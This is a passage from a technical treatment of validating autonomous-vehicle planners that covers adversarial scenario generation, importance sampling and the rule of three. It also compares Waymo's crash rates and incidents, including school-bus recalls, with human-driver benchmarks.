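Wang and colleagues report that people preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96.0 per cent of 623 comparisons with five rival models. The five include Vista and DrivingWorld, which did poorly in the counterfactual test of world models described earlier. Four of the five strayed several times as far from the requested ego path as ReactDrive did, so the other vehicles in their simulations were often reacting to a different manoeuvre. Because the 96.0 per cent figure pools all five models, it doesn't show how ReactDrive compares with Cosmos3, its closest competitor.

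These studies show that a response looks plausible, but a planner needs stronger evidence. Videos of a driver yielding and of a driver carrying on can both look natural. Viewers cannot tell from them whether 55 or 92.5 per cent of drivers would yield, and safety at the junction depends on that percentage. The random seeds in BirdDreams have the same limitation. An engineer could run 1,000 seeds and count the crashes, but this would give the real crash rate only if the seeds produced yielding and non-yielding drivers in the same proportions as real traffic.

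Wang and colleagues also measured how often vehicles appeared to collide after a change to the ego path, and treated fewer collisions as better. On Waymo scenes, the rate was 0.26 per cent of frames for ReactDrive and 0.47 per cent for Cosmos3. A low rate could be a fault in a test of influence, because a reckless entry will look safe if the simulated drivers get out of the way more reliably than people do. ReactDrive learned its responses only from paths that recorded ego vehicles took, so it may have learned that others make room for a bold driver from cases where they had already decided to yield.

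The experiments in driving simulators offer a better comparison. Engineers could put a traffic model in the participant's place, repeat the same manoeuvre, and compare how often and how late the model and the participants brake. In the Guelph study, most people hit the car that approached at a constant speed, so a traffic model that avoids it yields too readily to test a planner that relies on people braking. With 26 people in each version, this comparison could reveal a large error in the model but couldn't confirm a yielding rate, because a measured rate of 50 per cent would be uncertain by almost 20 percentage points either way.

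## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they happen

Simulated traffic copies ordinary driving, and most drivers yield, so an engineer can run the 5 m/s entry many times without encountering a driver who makes it fail. Testers therefore search for such drivers deliberately. The search can show how a planner fails, but it selects dangerous encounters, so testers have to estimate the failure rate separately.

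### Finding the driver who does not yield

The simplest search makes small changes to a recorded scene. Suppose in one recording of the junction, the approaching driver slowed at 1.5 m/s² as soon as the ego vehicle set off, and the ego vehicle crossed safely at 5 m/s. The tester reruns the scene, delaying the braking by another 0.1 s each time, and finds that the cars first touch at a delay of 0.6 s.

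*Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2025) generates crash scenarios from a collision type and time chosen by the tester. A neural network predicts where the tested car and another car would be at impact, and a polynomial planner gives the other car a smooth path to its predicted position. Three rule-based planners crashed in 29, 30 and 39 per cent of these scenarios. PDM, which assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current velocity, crashed most often. In scenarios with a left turn across oncoming traffic, PDM crashed in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for an IDM planner, which tended to brake early.

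A tester can also train an opponent. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* uses reinforcement learning to find the opponent's parameters $\theta$ that most affect the ego vehicle's performance:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; F(\pi_E,\, \pi_\theta)$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the ego vehicle's driving policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the opponent's, and $F$ measures the effect. Without further limits, the best opponent may simply ram the ego vehicle, and an engineer would learn little about the planner from that.

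Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead write down in advance what the opponent must do. Signal temporal logic is a language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Part of their specification for a lead car that brakes suddenly is

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0.8,\,2]}\;\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,1]}\;\big(a_H < -3.5\big)$$

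$\mathbf{F}$ means "at some time in this interval" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "throughout this interval". The lead car must therefore brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a full second, beginning at some time between 0.8 and 2 s. The formula also gives a score that measures how far a scene is from satisfying it. If the hardest braking that the lead car sustains for a full second is 3.2 m/s², the scene falls short by 0.3 m/s². An optimiser uses this score to find the smallest change to the original scene, called the seed, that makes it satisfy the whole specification.

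Zeng and colleagues also produce a safe response by the ego vehicle, to show that the crash is avoidable. If one optimiser adjusts both cars freely, it can meet the ego vehicle's safety conditions by moving the attacker out of the way. The method therefore assigns each condition to one car, and only that car may be moved to meet it. Without this rule, the share of attempts that produced a valid scenario fell from 71 per cent to 1 per cent. The method also plans the attacker's path first, assuming that the ego vehicle drives as it did in the seed scenario. When the method planned both cars together, the attacker's path followed the ego vehicle's response, and in 41 per cent of cut-ins the attacker would have hit an ego vehicle that didn't react.

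For an influence-aware planner, a useful opponent is a driver who appears to yield and then stops yielding. At the junction, this driver could slow at 1.5 m/s² until 0.7 s, the ego vehicle's last chance to stop, and then hold the remaining speed of about 9 m/s. The human car would reach the conflict area at 2.75 s, with the last 0.7 m of the ego vehicle still inside. The tests by Zeng and colleagues are mostly cut-ins and braking lead cars. At junctions, their method usually failed to generate a car turning across the ego vehicle's path, succeeding in 13 per cent of attempts on one set of recordings and at most 2 per cent on another.

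### Learned and reactive planners against specified opponents

Zeng and colleagues ran two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, on 100 generated scenes from each of two collections, nuScenes and CommonRoad, and on the unmodified seeds. A deterministic reactive planner served as a reference. A run counted as a failure if the ego vehicle caused a collision or left the drivable area. The brackets give 95 per cent intervals, and the last column is in percentage points:

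| Scenes | Planner | Failures, generated scenes | Failures, seeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 6% (2–10) | 0% (0–1) | +5 (2 to 10) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 17% (11–24) | 2% (0–5) | +15 (9 to 21) |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 13% (8–20) | 3% (0–7) | +10 (3 to 18) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 18% (8–28) | 4% (1–8) | +15 (5 to 25) |
| CommonRoad | Reactive planner | 8% (3–14) | 1% (0–4) | +7 (2 to 12) |

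Every interval for the difference lies above zero, and almost all the learned planners' added failures were collisions with the attacker. The comparison with the seeds is fairly strong evidence that the attacks caused these failures. However, the seeds were somewhat easy because Zeng and colleagues dropped scenes in which the original ego path already crashed or left the road. On CommonRoad, that path was Diffusion Planner's own plan.

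The failure rate depends heavily on the test settings. The generator makes the smallest change that creates a threat, so in the default braking scenes on nuScenes, the ego vehicle typically needed to brake at only 0.5 m/s². Zeng and colleagues then required scenes in which the lead car stopped completely and the ego vehicle needed to brake at more than 4 m/s², according to their stopping-distance formula. On the same 64 cases, Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 13 to 42 per cent, while Diffusion Planner's rose from 8 to 11 per cent.

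How often a planner crashes also depends on how much warning it gets. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) generates pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that emerge from behind other traffic, and controls how long each is visible before it would hit a reference vehicle. When this time rose from one second to three, the collision rate with cyclists for PDM-Closed, a planner tested in the previous section, fell from 59.1 per cent to 5.5 per cent. LatentDriver, a learned planner, collided more often when it had more time. In 29 cyclist situations, it avoided a crash with one second of warning but crashed with three. It was usually ahead of the reference vehicle, so in the one-second version it had probably passed before the cyclist arrived. An influence-aware planner that enters a junction also relies on passing first, so if it is tested against only one arrival time, it could avoid a crash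 by luck and be judged safe.

### Which failures count

A crash is evidence against a planner only if a competent driver could have avoided it. Otherwise, a tester could make any planner fail by having a car appear too close to avoid. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, applies this principle by forbidding collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation uses a simulation of a skilled and attentive human driver to determine which collisions are preventable.

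Zeng and colleagues call a scenario avoidable if at least one physically possible ego path follows the seed until 0.6 s after the attack becomes observable, stays on the road, and avoids all contact except being hit from behind by another car. The optimiser finds such a path using the attacker's future actions, which no driver would know. They therefore also tested simple braking in lane after the delay, without that information. Braking avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios from their main comparison and never required a deceleration above 2.0 m/s².

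Ma, Song and colleagues search a fixed library of 1,316 braking, accelerating and swerving manoeuvres. They label an encounter "Reactive" if at least one manoeuvre is safe when started at the moment the hazard appears. If none is, they repeat the search from the earlier moment when the hazard would have been visible if nothing had blocked the view. If a manoeuvre is safe only from that earlier start, they label the encounter "Anticipatory", and a planner may have to slow down before it can see the hazard to avoid a collision. The search uses the traffic's future movements, so it may find escapes that a real driver could not have chosen with confidence.

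Chen and colleagues do not report checking whether the collisions were avoidable. In their rear-end scenarios, the attacker can be behind the ego vehicle at impact, so PDM's 76 per cent crash rate in that category may include collisions that no sensible driver would be expected to prevent.

The choice of reference driver can considerably change how many crashes count as failures, even when the planner's behaviour is the same. Suppose a search finds 100 crashes in which a hazard appeared between 10 and 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, with the distances spread evenly. A reference driver who reacts in 0.6 s and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 16 m and would have avoided 70 of the crashes, so those 70 count as failures. A driver who reacts in 1.4 s and brakes equally hard stops in 24 m, so only 30 count.

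In *OnCue*, an immediate reaction could avoid 484 encounters, but a reaction delayed by 0.5 s could avoid only 378 of them. When the reference vehicle drove 20 per cent slower, more of the harder encounters could be avoided after the hazard appeared, including about half of the Anticipatory cases with pedestrians and cyclists. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes cut-ins that would require harder braking than any human driver showed in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. This rule is clear, but it also excludes emergencies that a machine with faster reactions might handle.

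When the reference driver takes over matters even more for an influence-aware planner. In the junction example where the human driver holds 10 m/s, suppose the reference driver takes over from the planner only at 1.5 s, when the human car can no longer stop short. Escaping then requires an immediate 4 m/s². A reference driver limited to 3 m/s² can't do that, so the test discards the crash as unavoidable, even though a competent driver would not have entered the junction. The check therefore has to begin before the planner commits, much as Ma, Song and colleagues look for a safe action before the hazard appears.

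Zeng and colleagues' definition of failure, like nuPlan's score, leaves out a crash between two other cars caused by one of them braking for the ego vehicle.

### What 3,000 clean encounters prove

To estimate how often a planner fails, the tester has to draw encounters in the proportions in which they occur on the road. Suppose that each encounter independently ends in a failure with probability $p$. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

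$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation uses $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 encounters, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

The encounters must be independent, and simulated ones often aren't. If the tester makes 30 slight variations of each of 100 recorded scenes, all 30 variations of a scene may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the tester has only 100 independent results, and the bound is 3 in 100. The rule also doesn't apply to scenes from an adversarial search, because the search changes how often dangerous drivers appear.

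Liu and colleagues put the human crash rate in Michigan at 3.00 per million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a planner crashes no more often than that, a tester would need a million miles without a crash. Serious crashes are rarer, so the same test for them would take more miles. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, estimate that demonstrating safety by ordinary simulated driving would take hundreds of millions of miles.

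### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous drivers common in the simulation and then correcting for it. Write $P(x)$ for the probability of encounter $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ for its probability in the altered simulation. If $A(x)$ is 1 when the encounter ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash probability is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,A(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim q$$

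The tester gives each crash less weight if the simulation made it more likely. Suppose that one driver in 1,000 doesn't yield, and that the planner crashes in 20 per cent of encounters with such drivers and in no others. The true crash probability is 2 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no crash. The tester instead makes half the drivers refuse to yield. The 1,000 runs now produce about 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, which is again 2 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 9.5 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 555,000 runs for the same precision.

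Feng and colleagues' 2021 method trains background vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous move, so it alters natural traffic only occasionally. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues concentrated this training on safety-critical moments. Members of the same group have since built the approach into a procedure for independent testers, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

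At each moment, their simulator considers what every nearby vehicle might do. It multiplies the probability of each action by the estimated chance that the action would lead to a crash. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and the simulator makes its dangerous actions more likely. All the others drive normally. An encounter's weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

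$$\frac{P(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_{k=0}^{T} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $s_k$ is the traffic situation at step $k$ and $u_k$ is what the other vehicles do.

The simulator estimates the chance of a crash using a model of human driving in place of the ego vehicle. A human-like driver may rarely enter in front of a car that has priority, so the simulator may not rate that car as dangerous if it merely holds its speed. The weights would still make the final estimate correct in the long run, but a test of realistic length could miss crashes in which the ego vehicle enters in front of such a car.

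### When the assumed frequency is wrong

The weights correct for the tester's changes to the simulation, but not for an error in $P$, the assumed frequency in real traffic. If one driver in 100 fails to yield instead of one in 1,000, the true crash probability in the example is 20 in 10,000. The tester still uses a weight of 0.002 and reports 2 in 10,000, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. More runs would narrow this interval without correcting the estimate.

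In the example with the waving drivers, the recordings give the share who don't yield as 7.5 per cent instead of 45 per cent. A crash estimate based on the lower figure is too low by a factor of six if the planner handles all non-yielding drivers equally well. In papers on importance sampling, "unbiased" means unbiased relative to the assumed traffic, so an unbiased estimate can still contain this error.

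Liu and colleagues try to use crash records to set how often simulated drivers behave dangerously. At each step, every simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The tester adjusts the probabilities of different errors until the mix of simulated crashes matches the records. The calculation assumes that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes. This holds only for small changes, so the tester at most halves or doubles each probability before running the simulation again. The final simulation of the Mcity test site produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00.

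A simulator can match the human crash rate and still be wrong about how often other drivers fail to respond. If human drivers pull out in front of someone with priority in one of every 1,000 junction crossings, and the approaching driver fails to respond in one of every 100 such cases, there is one crash in 100,000 crossings. A simulator in which people pull out ten times as often and approaching drivers fail to respond a tenth as often has the same crash rate. But a planner that pulls out in one of every ten crossings would crash once in 1,000 crossings on the road and only once in 10,000 in the simulator. Liu and colleagues also want the simulated everyday driving to match recordings, which would help to separate the two rates. However, they had no real data on traffic density, speed or waiting times at Mcity to compare with the simulation.

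Their test of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, gave 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier paper on the same simulator, *TeraSim* (2025), reported 4.16 per 1,000 miles, or about 2,000 times the human rate. The difference between these two multiples comes more from the human benchmark, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in the earlier paper, than from the measured crash rate. An error of a factor of two or even ten in the assumed traffic would not change the conclusion that Autoware crashes far more often than people, but it could easily reverse the conclusion for a planner that appears slightly safer than people.

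### Why each release needs a new estimate

The planner itself partly determines how many dangerous encounters it has. Liu and colleagues include this in their definition of behavioural safety, which covers avoiding dangerous situations, such as long periods in another driver's blind spot, as well as escaping from them. For a planner $\pi$, the crash rate per mile is

$$r_\pi = \sum_c \lambda_\pi(c)\; p_\pi(c)$$

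where $\lambda_\pi(c)$ is the number of encounters of type $c$ per mile and $p_\pi(c)$ is the probability that one of them ends in a crash. A scenario test that begins with the ego vehicle already entering the junction measures only $p_\pi$.

Suppose one software release makes a 5 m/s entry once per 1,000 miles, and one entry in 10,000 ends in a crash. These entries add 0.1 crashes per million miles. The next release gives slightly more weight to progress and makes 20 such entries per 1,000 miles. Even if each entry is as safe as before, the manoeuvre now adds 2 crashes per million miles, two-thirds of the human rate for all crashes. The true figure may well be higher, because the additional entries are ones the old release rejected.

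Reweighting the old release's test runs usually won't solve this. Each run would need a weight equal to the probability that the new planner makes the same choices, divided by the probability that the old planner made them. Where the old planner always waited, there are no entries to reweight. Regular drivers can also change their behaviour as they learn what the new release does.

Engineers should keep the encounters in which the planner failed and rerun them after each update, since an update may bring back an old fault. But if they repair the planner until it passes a set of 3,000 encounters, the rule of three no longer applies to that set, and they need a fresh sample. Even with fresh samples, repeated attempts weaken the evidence. A release with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 new encounters. If a developer submits 20 such releases with no real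 improvement, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent.

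## What crash and incident records from public roads show

Every crash estimate from a simulator depends on an assumed share of drivers who don't yield. Records from public roads don't depend on that assumption, because the drivers are real. But they mostly cover collisions and broken rules, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a planner was counting on another person to give way.

### Assertive driving in San Francisco

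Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and for years its cars had a reputation for being too polite. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. His colleague David Margines argued that assertive cars are also more predictable, because they do what people expect of other drivers. According to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), Margines also said company data showed the change had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

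Bindley reports some behaviour that directly affects other people. At a multilane four-way stop, a Waymo car set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. A pedestrian said another Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it, which caught him off guard.

Neither report shows that the planner relied on anyone to yield. At the four-way stop, the neighbouring car may already have been holding back the cross traffic. The pedestrian was already clear of the front of the car, so the planner may only have predicted that he would keep walking. Companies don't publish what the planner predicted or whether the car could still have stopped if the prediction was wrong, and an observer would need to know both to settle the question.

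Waymo's own publications give little evidence of whether its planner predicts how other drivers will respond to it. Waymo's *Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) explains that the planner adjusts where the car waits before a turn, partly by learning from other drivers at that intersection. A planner can imitate local habits in this way without predicting anyone's response. The conditional model by Tolstaya and colleagues came largely from Waymo, but it was published as research and may never have run in the taxis.

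### Two comparisons with human drivers

Crash rates for automated vehicles and human drivers are hard to compare because the reporting rules differ. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until June 2025 this included almost any physical contact. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or enough damage (at least $1,000 in California and Texas, and $300 in Arizona), and many don't report even those crashes.

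For *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed from July 2021 to December 2024, covering 977 incidents. They removed incidents that happened off public roads or with a person driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted the 159 incidents for which the answer was yes or maybe. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

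Excluding freeways, Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles by then, compared with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent interval: 60 to 75). It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin the two rates were nearly equal, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

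The study covers only one company's crash rate because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

On its public safety site, Waymo makes its own comparison, using the same federal crash reports but a different human benchmark:

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, to December 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
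| Where the human drivers drove | The whole urban area | The same counties, weighted towards places where Waymo drives most |
| Allowance for unreported crashes | Removed minor Waymo crashes | Added unreported human injury crashes |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

The percentages agree closely, but both of Waymo's rates are more than twice the Institute's. Part of the reason is that Waymo assumes police records miss 32 per cent of human injury crashes and raises its human rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, its human rate would be 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 per cent.

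In San Francisco, the human injury crash rate is 1.27 per million miles in the Institute's study and 6.71 in Waymo's. Adjusting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, leaving a factor of 3.6. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of area. The Institute's area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's study gives more weight to the dense parts of the city where its cars drive and where crash rates are generally higher. The Institute's comparison may therefore understate Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. Waymo's comparison better matches where its cars drive, but it depends more on a statistical model that the company chose.

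Both comparisons use the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted. Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower rate than this doesn't make a vehicle "safe". Almost half of the 64 Waymo cars in their study were empty, so fewer people were there to be injured. None of the crashes was fatal, but by the rule of three, 50 million miles without a death only puts an upper limit of about 0.06 per million miles on the fatal crash rate, and that limit is almost three times the human rate.

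### Crash rates since the driving style changed

The Institute's data end in December 2024, before the 2025 press reports of more assertive driving, so they provide little or no evidence about the newer style. Waymo's totals cover both periods, and an example on its site uses an earlier total, which allows a rough comparison.

By 71.1 million miles, Waymo cars had been in 34 crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, or 0.48 per million miles. By 271.3 million miles, the total was about 79, so the latest 200 million miles added about 45 crashes, or 0.22 per million. Those 200 million miles all came after January 2025, when Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, put the total distance at 56.7 million miles.

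The rate of these crashes roughly halved over the period when people noticed the cars becoming more assertive. The drop is too large to be due to chance, and it is fairly good evidence that the change in style didn't cause a large rise in serious crashes. Waymo also expanded its service and changed other parts of the software during the same period, so the drop doesn't confirm Margines's suggestion that assertiveness made the cars safer.

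A running total can also hide a bad release. If the injury crash rate had doubled over the most recent 20 million miles, Waymo's overall figure would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.72. The effect of one type of risky manoeuvre is even harder to detect. If bold junction entries caused one crash every five million miles, they would add 0.2 crashes per million miles. That is less than the uncertainty from chance alone, since the true rate behind the 1.28 in the Institute's study could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6.

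### Being hit from behind

Waymo's injury crashes divide unevenly by type. The middle column shows how many crashes the human benchmark would predict over the same distance:

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Between vehicles, sideways contact | 68 | 12 | 82% |
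| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The intersection figure is encouraging for any planner that edges into junctions, whatever its method. Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement in the table and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. They matter for influence-aware planners because an abrupt stop forces the driver behind to respond, whether or not the planner accounted for that driver.

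Teoh and colleagues counted striking and struck cars separately in two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Waymo cars struck another vehicle twice and were struck 13 times. For human drivers as a group the two counts are equal, because each crash has one striking car and one struck car. Per mile, Waymo cars were struck 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars, with a 95 per cent interval from 65 per cent less often to 3 per cent more often. If Waymo cars often braked sharply for no good reason, other drivers would probably hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars. The data show no sign of this, though they don't rule out a rate as high as the human one.

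The totals also don't show how many of the 13 followed an abrupt stop, since they count a vehicle hit while waiting at a red light the same as one hit after braking for a shadow. The study's judgements about blame provide some indirect evidence. Across all companies, including vehicles with a test driver, there were 53 front-to-rear crashes that people would probably or possibly have reported. The automated vehicle hit the other vehicle in three of them, but the researchers judged it the main or possibly the main contributor in seven. So in at least four, the automated vehicle may have been mainly to blame even though it didn't hit the other vehicle. Abrupt stops are an obvious possible cause, but the published tables don't give the causes.

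### School buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car drove past one in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By December, the Austin school district had counted 20 such incidents and Atlanta's schools six, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Austin asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and the company refused. It said it had updated the software by 17 November, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles.

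Many of the cars had stopped correctly at first. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect as cars setting off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that it had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited, the software could calculate that the car was in the bus's way, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

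This is the clearest public evidence that a deployed planner accounts for its own effect on other road users. But the error was nearly the opposite of the one at the junction. The planner put giving way ahead of a traffic law, rather than relying on the bus to give way. A planner with a courtesy penalty, like the one in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, could make the same mistake if engineers let the penalty outweigh the rules of the road.

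One of the Austin incidents comes closer to a case of the planner relying on someone else to give way. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. It isn't public whether the planner predicted that the student would wait or the car had enough room to pass regardless. Waymo says that the system for detecting and avoiding people kept working throughout, and the company had no reports of collisions when it announced the recall.

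The defect seems to have been new. The recall covers software released on or after 20 August 2025, so none of the 50 million miles in the Institute's study were driven with that software. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, the company's earlier miles were driven with different software and did not predict how safe the newer software would be around school buses. He also estimates that Waymo's record of passing school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure.

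The software update did not end the incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car moved and one that had been following it, and there were no crashes.

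In this case the wrong information came from a person, so correcting the planner's estimate of whether it was blocking the bus wouldn't have prevented the incident. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It has added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. NHTSA has since opened a second inquiry, into whether the recall worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

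### Santa Monica and other failures

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a street with children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, including whether it kept to the speed limit.

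Nothing published suggests that the planner predicted the child would see the car and stop. The main issue is whether it should have slowed before the child came into view, as in the "Anticipatory" encounters of *OnCue*. A planner that predicts movements without accounting for its own influence would face the same difficulty. If an influence-aware planner assumed that hidden pedestrians would hear the car and stay back, its path might look identical to an outside observer.

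Two recalls in 2026 concerned road conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns construction zones, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had found and dealt with the causes. A car cannot get a flooded lane or a construction zone to give way. Bindley describes police in San Bruno stopping a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn, which was a matter of following traffic rules.

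Most of the known incidents are therefore failures to follow traffic rules, to recognise a hazard or to slow down for one. None of the public accounts describes a car that wrongly expected a person to yield. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because incidents come to light only if someone is watching for them. Koopman notes that the school-bus reports came mainly from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people happening to see the cars. There is no similar camera enforcement for cars that pull out and force a driver with priority to brake hard.

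### What crash totals leave out

Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. It leaves out, for example, a crash in which one driver brakes for a Waymo car and the next driver runs into the first. Waymo reasonably explains that police records don't list vehicles that nobody hit, so the human benchmark leaves out the same kind of crash, and adding such crashes only to Waymo's count would be unfair. But this means the comparison can't show whether a planner causes them more often than people do.

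Companies may have to report a crash to NHTSA when their automated vehicle made no contact but someone alleges that it contributed. That depends on a person making the connection, and the vehicle may be a street away by the time the two drivers who collided get out. Insurance claims can also miss the automated vehicle's role. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* reports a reinsurer's finding that Waymo's cars produced 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles. A driver hit from behind because of something a Waymo car did could in principle claim against Waymo, but is more likely to claim against the driver who hit them.

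Near misses and forced yielding are even less likely to be recorded. The pedestrian who was caught off guard wasn't hurt and the car didn't touch him, so a newspaper reported his experience but crash rates don't include it. To count such events, researchers would have to film junctions where automated vehicles operate, or use movement data from the vehicles' own sensors.

Researchers would also need to record how hard people brake and how late they start, as well as the time between one vehicle leaving the conflict area and the next one arriving, which is a common measure of a near miss. Suppose the ego vehicle enters the junction at 5 m/s. A driver who slows steadily at 1.5 m/s² from the start arrives 0.4 s after the ego vehicle has gone. A driver who does nothing for 1.5 s and then brakes fully stops just short of the area and never arrives while the ego vehicle is there. Judged by the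 time gap alone, the first encounter looks more dangerous, although the second driver had to brake more than three times as hard and had no time left.

A driver who has waved the ego vehicle through may slow in exactly the same way as one who felt forced to yield, so researchers can't reliably tell the two apart from their movements. But they can compare how often drivers brake hard for automated cars and for human-driven cars entering the same junction in similar traffic. If drivers brake hard twice as often for the automated cars, the planner is probably pushing in more than people do, even if nobody has crashed.

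Waymo could learn more than any outside observer because its engineers know which plan the car chose and have sensor measurements, which the company already uses to estimate how much a collision changed each vehicle's speed. If the planner predicts responses to its plans, the engineers could compare predicted with actual braking on every entry, including the thousands that end without contact. This would show whether drivers respond later or less often than predicted, which can't be determined from crash totals or incident reports.

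## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Comparing predicted with actual braking would show how wrong a response model is, but someone still has to decide whether a vehicle that relies on it is safe enough to release. Developers set out the reasoning for that decision in a safety case so that others can check it.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim the developer wants others to accept, such as "this vehicle can enter junctions ahead of approaching traffic without unreasonable risk". An argument divides that claim into smaller ones and explains why together they establish it. Each smaller claim rests on evidence, such as a proof, test results or a record of driving on public roads.

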